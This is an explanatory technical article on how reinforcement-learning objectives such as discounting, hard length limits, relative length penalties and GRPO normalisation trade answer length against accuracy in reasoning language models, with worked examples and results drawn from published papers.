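# Speed and Solution Quality in Trained AI Systems: When Improving One Harms the Other

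## What is the difference between finding a solution sooner and finding a better one?

In machine learning, solution speed is how quickly a system reaches a solution, and solution quality is how good the solution is. Training can improve either. A chess program may learn to find the same moves in half the time, or it may take as long as before and find stronger ones. Speed and quality often improve together, which makes the two improvements easy to confuse. They can also conflict. A training method may make a system faster but worse at problems that need more time, and this change will look like progress on a test with a short time limit.

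The distinction matters for language models because developers now train them to work through hard problems at length. The models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token adds to the time and money spent.

### Policies, rewards and checkable tasks

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the actions are tokens and the trained network is the policy. A reward is a numerical score for what the policy did. Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts the policy to increase its expected reward, and the base model is the model before that training begins. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before their final answer.

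Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is the variety that developers use on tasks whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set it out as follows. The model receives a prompt x and writes a sequence of tokens y. A verifier V then returns a reward r = V(x, y), which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In mathematics the verifier compares the answer with a known one; in programming it runs unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output for given inputs. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

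J(θ) = E[r],

where the average runs over the prompts and over the answers that the policy gives to each.

J is the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over problems. It has no term for the length or soundness of the reasoning, and a success on an easy problem counts as much as one on a hard problem. Developers who want shorter answers have to change the objective, for instance by adding a length penalty (a deduction that grows with the length of the answer) or by discounting rewards that arrive late.

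### Three measures of speed and three kinds of quality

Speed can mean the length of one attempt, the number of attempts before one succeeds, or the amount of computation used in training.

The length of an attempt is easiest to measure in tokens, though users care more about time and money. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under token limits, notes that how token count relates to computation, delay or price depends on the model's configuration and the hardware that runs it. A model that writes half as many tokens on slower hardware may keep its user waiting just as long. For agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine, length can also be measured in rounds of tool use.

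Giving an agent more attempts cannot always make up for making each attempt shorter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must search for the director's name, then search for that person's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent never reaches the second, however many attempts it makes.

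Training compute differs from both because it is needed only once, before anyone uses the model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe building Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They expected that starting from a model already trained on ordinary text would give better results than training from scratch. The results were no better, but training converged more quickly, so they kept the method. Other training methods converge quickly but level off at lower quality.

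The most familiar measure of quality is success per attempt, the chance that a single answer is correct. Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, and it estimates what the model can solve at all. The remaining kind of quality includes every property that the reward does not score. For example, a unit test checks what a program returns, but not whether another programmer could read the code or an attacker could exploit it.

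Models can rank differently on coverage than on reliability, the chance that a model succeeds every time. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, each model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. An Opus model completed 17 at least once and six of those all eight times. The Gemini model had wider coverage, but a bank that wanted a task done correctly every time would have reason to prefer the Opus model.

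### When a success rate measures speed

The probability that an attempt succeeds measures solution quality when a solver has only one attempt, but determines how quickly it finds a solution when it can check its work and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent, and a reliable check detects every failure, we can calculate the expected number of attempts, E. The solver makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

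Now suppose training raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. Users who get only one try receive correct answers twice as often. Users who can check an answer and try again eventually get a correct one either way, but they now need five tries on average instead of ten. Both groups use the same model, but they differ in whether a failed attempt does lasting harm and whether anyone can tell that it failed.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same reasoning to money. The expected cost of a correct solution is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, and it is infinite where the success rate is zero. The expected number of attempts varies widely between problems. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which means about 1.1, 5.9 and 200 expected attempts.

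Near certainty of success requires more than the average number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a chance s of at least one success takes log(1 − s) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. For a 95% chance, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives 29 attempts at p = 0.1 and 149 at p = 0.02. The weaker system needs about five times as many attempts, but if each of its attempts costs a tenth as much, its total cost is roughly half that of the stronger system.

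Making more attempts helps much only if there is a reliable way to pick out a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from precision, the ability to identify the correct answer among the attempts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, tried problems from the MATH dataset, its coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Common ways of choosing an answer without an answer key, such as taking a majority vote or having a second model score the candidates, improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range, so they missed nearly all the extra correct answers. Unit tests made it possible to check attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults from actual software projects, and there an open DeepSeek model went from solving 15.9% of issues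 with one attempt to 56% with 250.

A second difficulty is that 1/p gives the expected number of tries for a single problem, and an average success rate hides the differences between problems. If half the problems in a set have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average is 0.5, which suggests two tries per problem, but the true mean is about 5.6. The first round solves half the set. Nine-tenths of the remaining problems are hard, so the second round solves only 18% of them, and the third solves about 11% of what is left after that. *The Retry Tax* (2026) studies this change in the mix of unsolved problems, and for the same reason separates the average cost of a completed task from the cost of completing one more.

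### Performance profiles

The idea that quality depends on time spent is older than language models. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it. A correct answer that comes too late is worth no more than no answer. They proposed anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment, always return some answer, and give answers that improve in a well-behaved way with time. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed methods for controlling systems built from several such algorithms.

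Dean and Boddy plotted the quality of each procedure's answer against time and called the curve its performance profile. One profile is a single step, with no value before a certain moment and constant value after it. Another rises in a straight line, and a third rises steeply and then flattens, showing diminishing returns. Dean and Boddy argued that step-shaped procedures do well when the time available hardly varies, and that gradual ones outperform them in many settings where it varies a lot.

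If a language model writes its answer only after a long chain of thought, cutting it off early leaves no answer to grade, so its score on any one problem rises in something close to a single step as the limit on reasoning is raised. The average score over many problems rises smoothly because the problems need different amounts of reasoning. A low score under a tight limit can therefore mean that the model reasoned badly or merely that it had not finished.

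The table compares two hypothetical systems. System A answers 60% of problems correctly when each attempt may use 1,000 tokens, and 65% when it may use 10,000. System B answers 50% and 80% correctly at the same limits. The last column gives the expected number of tokens per correct answer, assuming that failures can be detected and retried and that every problem is equally hard for the system.

| System | Tokens per attempt | Correct on one attempt | Expected tokens per correct answer |
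|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60% | 1,667 |
| A | 10,000 | 65% | 15,385 |
| B | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 80% | 12,500 |

A is better when only one short attempt is allowed, and B is better when one long attempt is allowed. If both profiles are straight lines between the two points, they cross at 4,600 tokens. When attempts can be repeated, short attempts by either system use far fewer tokens per correct answer than B's long attempts, even though B's long attempts have the highest success rate in the table. Which system is better therefore depends on the token budget and whether attempts can be repeated.

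That conclusion depends on the problems being equally difficult. Suppose instead that A, at 1,000 tokens, always solves the same six problems out of ten and never the other four. It still scores 60% on one attempt, but more attempts don't raise the score. B's longer attempts may be the only way to solve the other four.

Real systems show the same dependence on budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports the accuracy of six reasoning models at limits from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens, with each limit applied afterwards to the same stored answers so that nothing else changed. Accuracy fell substantially as the limit tightened, but at very different rates, and the models that used fewer tokens when unrestricted tended to lose less. Brown and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one at equal total computation, which allowed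 the small model more attempts. The small model always had higher coverage on MATH, while the large model almost always did on competitive programming problems.

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a whole profile in one number, the area under the curve, which is higher for methods that become good early than for methods that reach the same final quality only at the largest budget. The ranking can depend on the range of budgets chosen. With straight-line profiles, B averages 65% and A 62.5% over the range from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but A would come first if the range stopped at 4,600 tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) accordingly treats a measured success rate as a property of a stated combination of model, procedure, software and budget, not as an intrinsic property of the model.

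### Removing waste and trading quality for speed

Profiles also show when a system has become faster without losing quality. If B often reaches the right answer within 5,000 tokens and spends the rest of its allowance repeating checks that change nothing, training that removes this waste would let it score 80% at 5,000 tokens. Its profile would move to the left without falling at any point, so every user would be at least as well off.

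An operator who limits B to 1,000 tokens also gets answers sooner, but accuracy drops to 50%. This trades accuracy for speed without changing B's profile, and the operator can reverse it by raising the limit. Training that turned B's profile into A's would raise accuracy on short attempts by ten points but lower it on long attempts by fifteen, and no setting at the time of use could restore those fifteen points.

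A system can waste resources through how it organises attempts as well as within each attempt. *h1* (2026), on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and successes cost an average of $12. Two attempts run in parallel, both cancelled at the first proof, succeed 99% of the time, and successes cost an average of $8. The pair does better on both measures because when one attempt would be slow and expensive, the other usually finds a proof quickly and ends it.

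A claim that a speed-up did no harm is supported only for the qualities that someone checked. Accuracy on one attempt may stay the same at every budget while coverage shrinks, so coverage has to be measured separately.

### Measuring coverage with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success probability p, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

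pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score for a set of problems is the average of this quantity. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. As k grows the easy problems soon contribute their full share, and what still moves the curve is the number of problems with p close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the shape of the curve at large k from exactly that part of the distribution.

Nobody knows p, so pass@k has to come from samples. Drawing k answers once and looking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers per problem (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

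1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Any particular group of k independent answers fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the average over all groups has that same expected value. The estimator is therefore unbiased: over many repetitions it is right on average. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

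Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the formula consistently underestimates pass@k. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the substitution gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, while the estimator above gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The substitution amounts to drawing answers from the pool and putting each one back, so the same failure can count twice.

The score also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. With its weights fixed, one of the Codex models scored best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, because a wider variety of answers helps when only one has to be right.

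How far pass@k measures what a model "can" do is debatable. Zhai and colleagues point out that a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% might mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more consistently solves problems it already solved occasionally. They define a policy's capability boundary as the set of problems it solves at least once under unlimited sampling. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to that set, and improves efficiency if it raises the success rate on problems in the set both before and after training. The distinction is useful, but the limit cannot be taken literally because, as Brown and colleagues observe, a model that gives some probability to every sequence of tokens will eventually solve every problem. Coverage is therefore meaningful only at a k that is feasible to run. Zhai and colleagues stop at 64, where a problem with p = 0.001 will usually count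 as unsolvable.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers to call coverage an average success rate after k attempts, because the word "coverage" suggests that a model either can or cannot solve each problem. When the verifier checks only a final number, a large k also gives bad reasoning many chances to produce the right one by luck. Good unit tests mostly avoid this problem.

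### Silent degradation

Silent degradation is a decline in some quality while the measures people are watching hold steady or improve. Those measures may be accurate for the quality they track but not cover the one that is declining.

Suppose that before training, a model solves six of ten problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other four with probability 0.05. After training, it solves the six with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four. Its accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) rises from 32% to 54%, but the expected share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) falls from nearly 100% to 60%. Yue and colleagues report this pattern in actual RLVR training, where pass@1 rose as pass@256 fell.

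Whether the loss matters depends on how the model is used. A customer who asks each question once is better off after the training in this example, but a mathematician who can check proofs by machine and is willing to run a hundred attempts has lost the solutions to four problems out of ten. A loss in an unscored property is harder to find because it doesn't show up in pass@k at any value of k. For example, pass@1 and pass@256 may both rise while a model drifts towards code that passes every test but that nobody can maintain.

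## How do training objectives reward speed?

Developers who want RLVR to favour shorter answers can discount the reward for each token of delay, subtract a fixed amount per token, cut answers off at a length limit, or penalise answers that are longer than others to the same prompt. These rules balance speed and success differently. Ordinary training code can also reward length without developers intending it.

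A hypothetical short policy answers correctly 80% of the time and always writes 1,000 tokens, while a long policy answers correctly 90% of the time and always writes 5,000. If only the success rate counts, the long policy is better.

### Discounting and token costs

A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step that passes before it arrives. If a policy writes L tokens and succeeds with probability p, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer at the end, its value is

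V = p·γ^L.

At γ = 0.9999, the short policy is worth more than the long one (0.72 versus 0.55). At γ = 0.99999, the long policy is worth more (0.86 versus 0.79). Their values are equal when γ^4000 = 0.8/0.9, so the long policy becomes the better one above about γ = 0.99997.

Such small changes matter because the discount compounds over thousands of tokens. At 0.9999, a game of 50 moves would keep 99.5% of its final reward, but an answer of 5,000 tokens keeps only 61%. Even a policy that always answered correctly in 5,000 tokens would then earn less discounted reward than the short policy. If both policies needed ten times as many tokens, the factor at which the preferred policy switches would rise to about 0.999997, so a factor chosen on easy problems can penalize length far too heavily on problems that need long reasoning.

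Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), which describes lower values as a largely unexplored way to control length. *SHAPE* (2026) divides the reasoning into segments and lowers a segment's discount factor from 1 towards a fixed minimum as the segment gets longer. Each segment earns roughly the increase in an estimate of how promising the reasoning is, minus a "reasoning tax", which is that estimate multiplied by one minus the discount factor. Padding therefore reduces the reward most when the model is already close to an answer.

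A fixed cost c per token gives a simpler formula:

V = p − c·L.

The long policy uses 4,000 more tokens to raise the success rate by 0.1, so the shorter policy scores higher once c exceeds 0.1/4,000, or 0.000025 per token.

The two rules are similar for small discounts, because γ^L is close to 1 − (1 − γ)L, but they score wrong answers differently. Under discounting, a wrong answer earns zero at any length. A per-token penalty c applies to wrong answers too, so it also rewards giving up early on problems the model cannot solve. If c is above 0.0008, both policies have negative value, and a policy that writes nothing scores better than either.

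### Blackwell optimality

A developer who wants shorter answers with no loss of accuracy needs a discount factor γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell made this idea precise in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest value at every discount factor between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. Of the two policies above, the long one is Blackwell optimal because it has the higher value whenever γ is between 0.99997 and 1.

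If a third policy is correct 90% of the time in 4,000 tokens, its value is 0.9·γ^4000. This is higher than the long policy's value at every γ between 0 and 1, and higher than the short policy's when γ is above about 0.99996. The third policy is therefore the only Blackwell optimal one. Without a discount, it would tie with the long policy, because both succeed 90% of the time. Any discount favours the shorter of the two, and a small enough discount doesn't change the order of policies with different success rates.

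Blackwell proved that every finite decision problem has at least one such policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarises the proof. For any two policies and any starting state, the difference in value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a highest γ below 1 at which the values of any two policies cross, and the ranking can't change beyond it.

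Grand-Clément and Petrik also define the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is Blackwell optimal. It depends on the problem and the available policies, and is about 0.99996 for the three policies here.

### Discounting applied to reasoning models

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) applies this theory to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The paper's theorem assumes that answers have a maximum length H, that the model receives no reward until it ends its answer, and that a deterministic verifier then returns a reward of 1 or 0. Under these assumptions, every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest success rate of any policy in the class considered. Among policies with that success rate, its successful answers are the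 shortest on average.

The proof expands the value around γ = 1. If ε = 1 − γ and L is the average length of successful answers, then

V = p·(1 − ε(L − 1)) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε² in size. (The formula has L − 1 because the first token carries no discount.) As ε approaches zero, p decides between any two policies with different success rates. Between policies with the same p, the term containing L decides.

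A second theorem shows that a Blackwell optimal policy exists if the class of policies is finite. A network that samples its tokens can represent infinitely many policies. Ayoub and colleagues therefore consider models that always choose the most probable token when in use. These models can represent only finitely many policies if answers have a maximum length.

The authors conclude that accuracy and length do not trade off until answers fall below a threshold length that varies by problem. If so, training can cut wasted tokens by replacing the 5,000-token policy with the 4,000-token one, but the conclusion offers no way to reach 1,000 tokens without losing ten points of accuracy. It also concerns the best policy in a class, which training may not find, and does not settle the length of failed answers.

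An actual training run uses one fixed γ, which determines how much a policy's success rate must rise to justify extra tokens. For 4,000 extra tokens, it must rise by a factor of at least 1.04 at γ = 0.99999 and 1.49 at γ = 0.9999. For a finite set of problems, some γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for all of them, but the hardest problem determines how close it must be. The paper also derives a general upper bound on this threshold. The bound depends on the number of states, and every possible text counts as a state, so it is far too close to 1 to help in choosing γ.

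The authors instead chose γ by trial. They looked for the strongest discount that still preserved the training accuracy of an undiscounted run, and suggest a bisection search for finding it. Their reward was

R = γ^K·r_correct + r_format,

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised rapid departures from a recent copy of the model, because a policy that shortens its answers too quickly can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

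With these precautions, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct kept its accuracy of 91.1% on GSM8K while its average response fell from 218 tokens to 170. On the harder MATH problems, its accuracy went from 64.80% to 64.55% and its average response from 491 tokens to 385. Llama 3 8B-Instruct also wrote shorter answers on both sets, with slightly higher accuracy.

After training on a different collection, two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B-Instruct, gave shorter responses on all four sets of test problems. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell on olympiad problems for both models, from 36.9% to 35.7% for Phi-4 and from 35.1% to 34.8% for Qwen. The largest gain was ten points for Phi-4 on AMC 2023, or about four more correct answers out of only 40.

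These results support the claim that a mild discount can remove waste, but they partly reflect how the authors chose their settings. Among the configurations that matched or exceeded undiscounted accuracy in training, they reported the one with the shortest answers. They also adjusted the number of answers per prompt to equalise the total amount of text where the discounted runs would have seen much less. Average responses in every test were below 1,300 tokens, so the experiments provide little evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, smaller values of γ reliably shortened answers, and accuracy fell when the discount became too strong.

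### Hard limits

A hard limit, or truncation, gives no reward to any answer longer than τ tokens:

R = 1 if the answer is correct and L ≤ τ, and R = 0 otherwise.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this reward for its simplicity, since it has no coefficient to balance correctness against length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a general formula that adds a correctness term to a weighted length term. Truncation is the special case where the separate correctness term is zero.

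A limit of 5,000 tokens leaves the long policy with a value of 0.9, but a limit of 4,999 reduces it to zero. The change is less abrupt in practice because answers vary in length. If the short policy always finishes in time, the long policy stays ahead until the limit removes a ninth of the answers it would have got right. A limit also removes all reward on problems that no short answer can solve, whereas discounting would still favour the long policy on them because the short policy's value is zero.

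Training without an explicit reward for speed usually still limits the number of tokens a model can generate, because developers have to stop generation somewhere. Ayoub and colleagues define undiscounted accuracy as success within H tokens. In their experiments, the limit was 786 tokens for GSM8K and 4,096 for the larger models' training problems. A policy that needs more tokens than the limit earns no reward, with or without discounting.

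Some developers penalize answers that exceed the length limit more than wrong ones. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) give an overlong answer a reward of −1 and an ordinary wrong answer a reward of 0. In their early experiments, about 10% of answers were abnormally long because the model kept repeating itself.

### Penalties relative to other answers

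Another approach compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use the reward

R = 1{correct}·(1 − α·σ((L − m)/s)).

Here 1{correct} is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that prompt. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the standardised length into a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient α, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the largest possible deduction. At α = 0 length has no effect, and at α = 0.4 the reward for a correct answer is between 0.6 and 1. In the experiments, larger values of α saved more tokens but reduced accuracy more.

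Suppose a model sometimes follows the short policy and sometimes the long one, so that half its correct answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 5,000. The lengths then lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, where σ is 0.27 and 0.73. The average rewards are

short: 0.8·(1 − 0.27α)
long: 0.9·(1 − 0.73α),

and they are equal at α ≈ 0.23. At α = 0.1 the long policy wins by 0.83 to 0.78. At α = 0.4 the short one wins by 0.71 to 0.64.

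This happens even though every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Arora and Zanette prove that their objective preserves accuracy in an idealised setting, where the model can learn any distribution over answers and every prompt has at least one correct answer available. Such a model can be right every time, so only length remains to improve. The proof does not cover a model that has to choose between 80% and 90% success. *SHAPE* also guarantees that a correct solution earns more than a wrong one, but that alone does not ensure that the success rate will hold.

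A relative penalty also does not depend on the overall length of the answers. The average deduction would be about α/2 whether a model's answers were all close to 5,000 tokens or all close to 1,000. The pressure to shorten answers comes from differences in length between answers to the same prompt, so it does not ease as the model becomes more concise.

In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this puts too much pressure on long answers to hard problems. They use absolute length instead and give a correct answer the reward 1 + b/L^k, where L is its length in tokens and b and k are positive constants. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.017 more than one of 600, but an answer of 7,000 earns only 0.002 more than one of 10,000. Because the approach treats length as a sign of difficulty, a model that writes thousands of unnecessary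 tokens on an easy question faces little pressure to stop.

### How normalisation magnifies a small penalty

The coefficient in the reward may say little about how strongly training responds to it. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage,

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

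Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In a group of eight answers, four correct and four wrong, with no length penalty, the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight answers are correct, but four are short and four are long, Arora and Zanette's penalty with α = 0.01 gives the short ones a reward of about 0.997 and the long ones about 0.993. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these rewards produces advantages of +1 and −1 again, so training discourages the long correct answers as strongly as it discouraged the wrong ones.

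Arora and Zanette calculate a more general case, in which every answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so α cancels and the shortest answer always has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73. Accuracy dropped sharply when they trained with rewards divided by the standard deviation in this way. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other answers without dividing, which gives advantages of only about +0.003 and −0.003 in the example with eight correct answers. *APR* (2026) describes the same cancellation and avoids it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out groups in which every answer is correct.

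In groups that mix right and wrong answers, subtracting the mean reward can also make training discourage a correct answer. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers, which receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and three wrong answers, which receive 0. The mean is 0.255, so the longest correct answer falls below it, and the penalty changes that answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that this is hard to avoid when nearly all the answers in a group are correct, for instance 15 out of 16, because the advantages in a group must add up to zero.

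Wrong answers also distort the comparison of lengths if they earn zero and carry no length penalty, because they lower the group's average penalty. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones average 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is proportional to length. The algorithm then in effect compares each correct answer with a baseline of 1,000 tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that this makes it harder to separate necessary reasoning from waste, particularly early in training, when few answers are correct.

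Penalizing overlong answers can reward wrong ones. If half the answers in a group exceed the length limit and earn −1, while the other half are within the limit but wrong and earn 0, the second half get an advantage of +1. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues clip the advantages so that correct answers always have a positive advantage and wrong answers never do.

### Length rewards that nobody intended

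GRPO can also change the length of answers when the reward has no length term. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this to a division in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens, L, so each token has weight A/L, where A is the answer's advantage. The objective that GRPO is meant to maximise gives every token the full weight A.

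For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the weight on each token is −0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens and −0.0002 if it has 5,000. The longer answer is penalised less per token, so training favours long answers among the wrong ones. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that, as a result, training only on correct answers tends to shorten responses and training only on wrong answers tends to lengthen them.

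Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from dividing by length may explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which became steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, was learning to reason more deeply.

To test the idea, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, using standard GRPO and a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under standard GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this further growth. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave substantially shorter wrong answers on test problems, and the researchers report that its reasoning performance held up. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation,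 a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Because the comparison removed both divisions at once, it does not show how much of the effect came from removing the division by length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly found that training on both correct and incorrect answers with a related method produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. The size of the effect seems to depend on the starting model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base was unstable, and wrong answers were much longer than correct ones. Training was stable with a model that had already learned to write long reasoning and whose answers to a given prompt varied less in length.

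The division by length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an earlier algorithm, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

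## Does training a model to reason in fewer tokens make it less accurate?

Researchers who train reasoning models to write less disagree about why accuracy sometimes falls. Some think shorter reasoning itself causes the loss, because hard problems need long reasoning and a model that has learned to stop early will miss some of them. Others blame unstable training or a length penalty applied to the wrong answers, and think better training would produce equally short answers without the loss.

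These views lead to different predictions. If shorter reasoning itself lowers accuracy, every method that brings a model down to a given length should reduce accuracy by about the same amount. If the training method causes the loss, two methods can reach the same length with different accuracy, and the better one should match a model trained without a length penalty.

### What to compare a shortened model with

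Most of the experiments start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 billion (1.5B) or 7 billion (7B) parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1 model. Further reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to make these small models more accurate even if the reward ignores length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO raised the 7B model's score from 52.4% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. If the same training with a length penalty produced a score of 55%, the model would beat the original but still score about two points lower than it would have without the penalty. A model trained with a length penalty should therefore be compared with a control trained the same way without one.

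AIME scores are also noisy. Each year's set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Four papers report the accuracy of the unmodified 7B model on AIME 2024. Arora and Zanette measured 55.7%, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured 55.4% in *DLER*. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports 52.4%, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report 52.3% in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A three-point gap between two papers may therefore come from differences in testing, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

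### Evidence that shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained both models at five values of α, which sets the largest deduction for a long correct answer. Each run used 3,200 mathematics problems over 100 steps. The table gives the 7B model's average tokens per answer and its accuracy, with α = 0 as the control. GSM8K has the easiest problems and AIME the hardest.

| 7B model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
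|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 tokens, 92.6% | 4,044 tokens, 93.3% | 13,173 tokens, 55.7% |
| α = 0 | 1,346 tokens, 93.6% | 3,340 tokens, 92.7% | 11,725 tokens, 53.7% |
| α = 0.05 | 943 tokens, 92.7% | 3,259 tokens, 92.3% | 10,768 tokens, 56.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 813 tokens, 91.7% | 2,824 tokens, 92.1% | 10,893 tokens, 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 tokens, 88.9% | 1,978 tokens, 88.3% | 9,209 tokens, 53.3% |
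| α = 0.4 | 106 tokens, 82.3% | 1,719 tokens, 83.3% | 9,832 tokens, 51.3% |

Mild penalties reduced accuracy only slightly. At α = 0.1, the model used 15% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the control, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. At α = 0.4, it used about half as many tokens as the control, and accuracy fell by 9.4 points. On GSM8K, the same penalty reduced token use by 92% and accuracy by 11.3 points. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern, with MATH-500 accuracy falling from 85.3% in the control to 73.0% at the strongest penalty.

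On AIME, the strongest penalty cut tokens by only 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Arora and Zanette sampled ten answers to each question, so the accuracy difference is about seven answers out of 300, and the scores do not fall steadily as α rises. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that training for shorter reasoning reduces accuracy on the easier problems, but little evidence either way on the hardest.

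Accuracy fell most on easy problems because nearly all the answers to them are correct, so differences in reward come almost entirely from length. Training then keeps pushing for shorter answers until the model starts to make mistakes. On a hard problem, most of the difference in reward comes from whether the answer is right.

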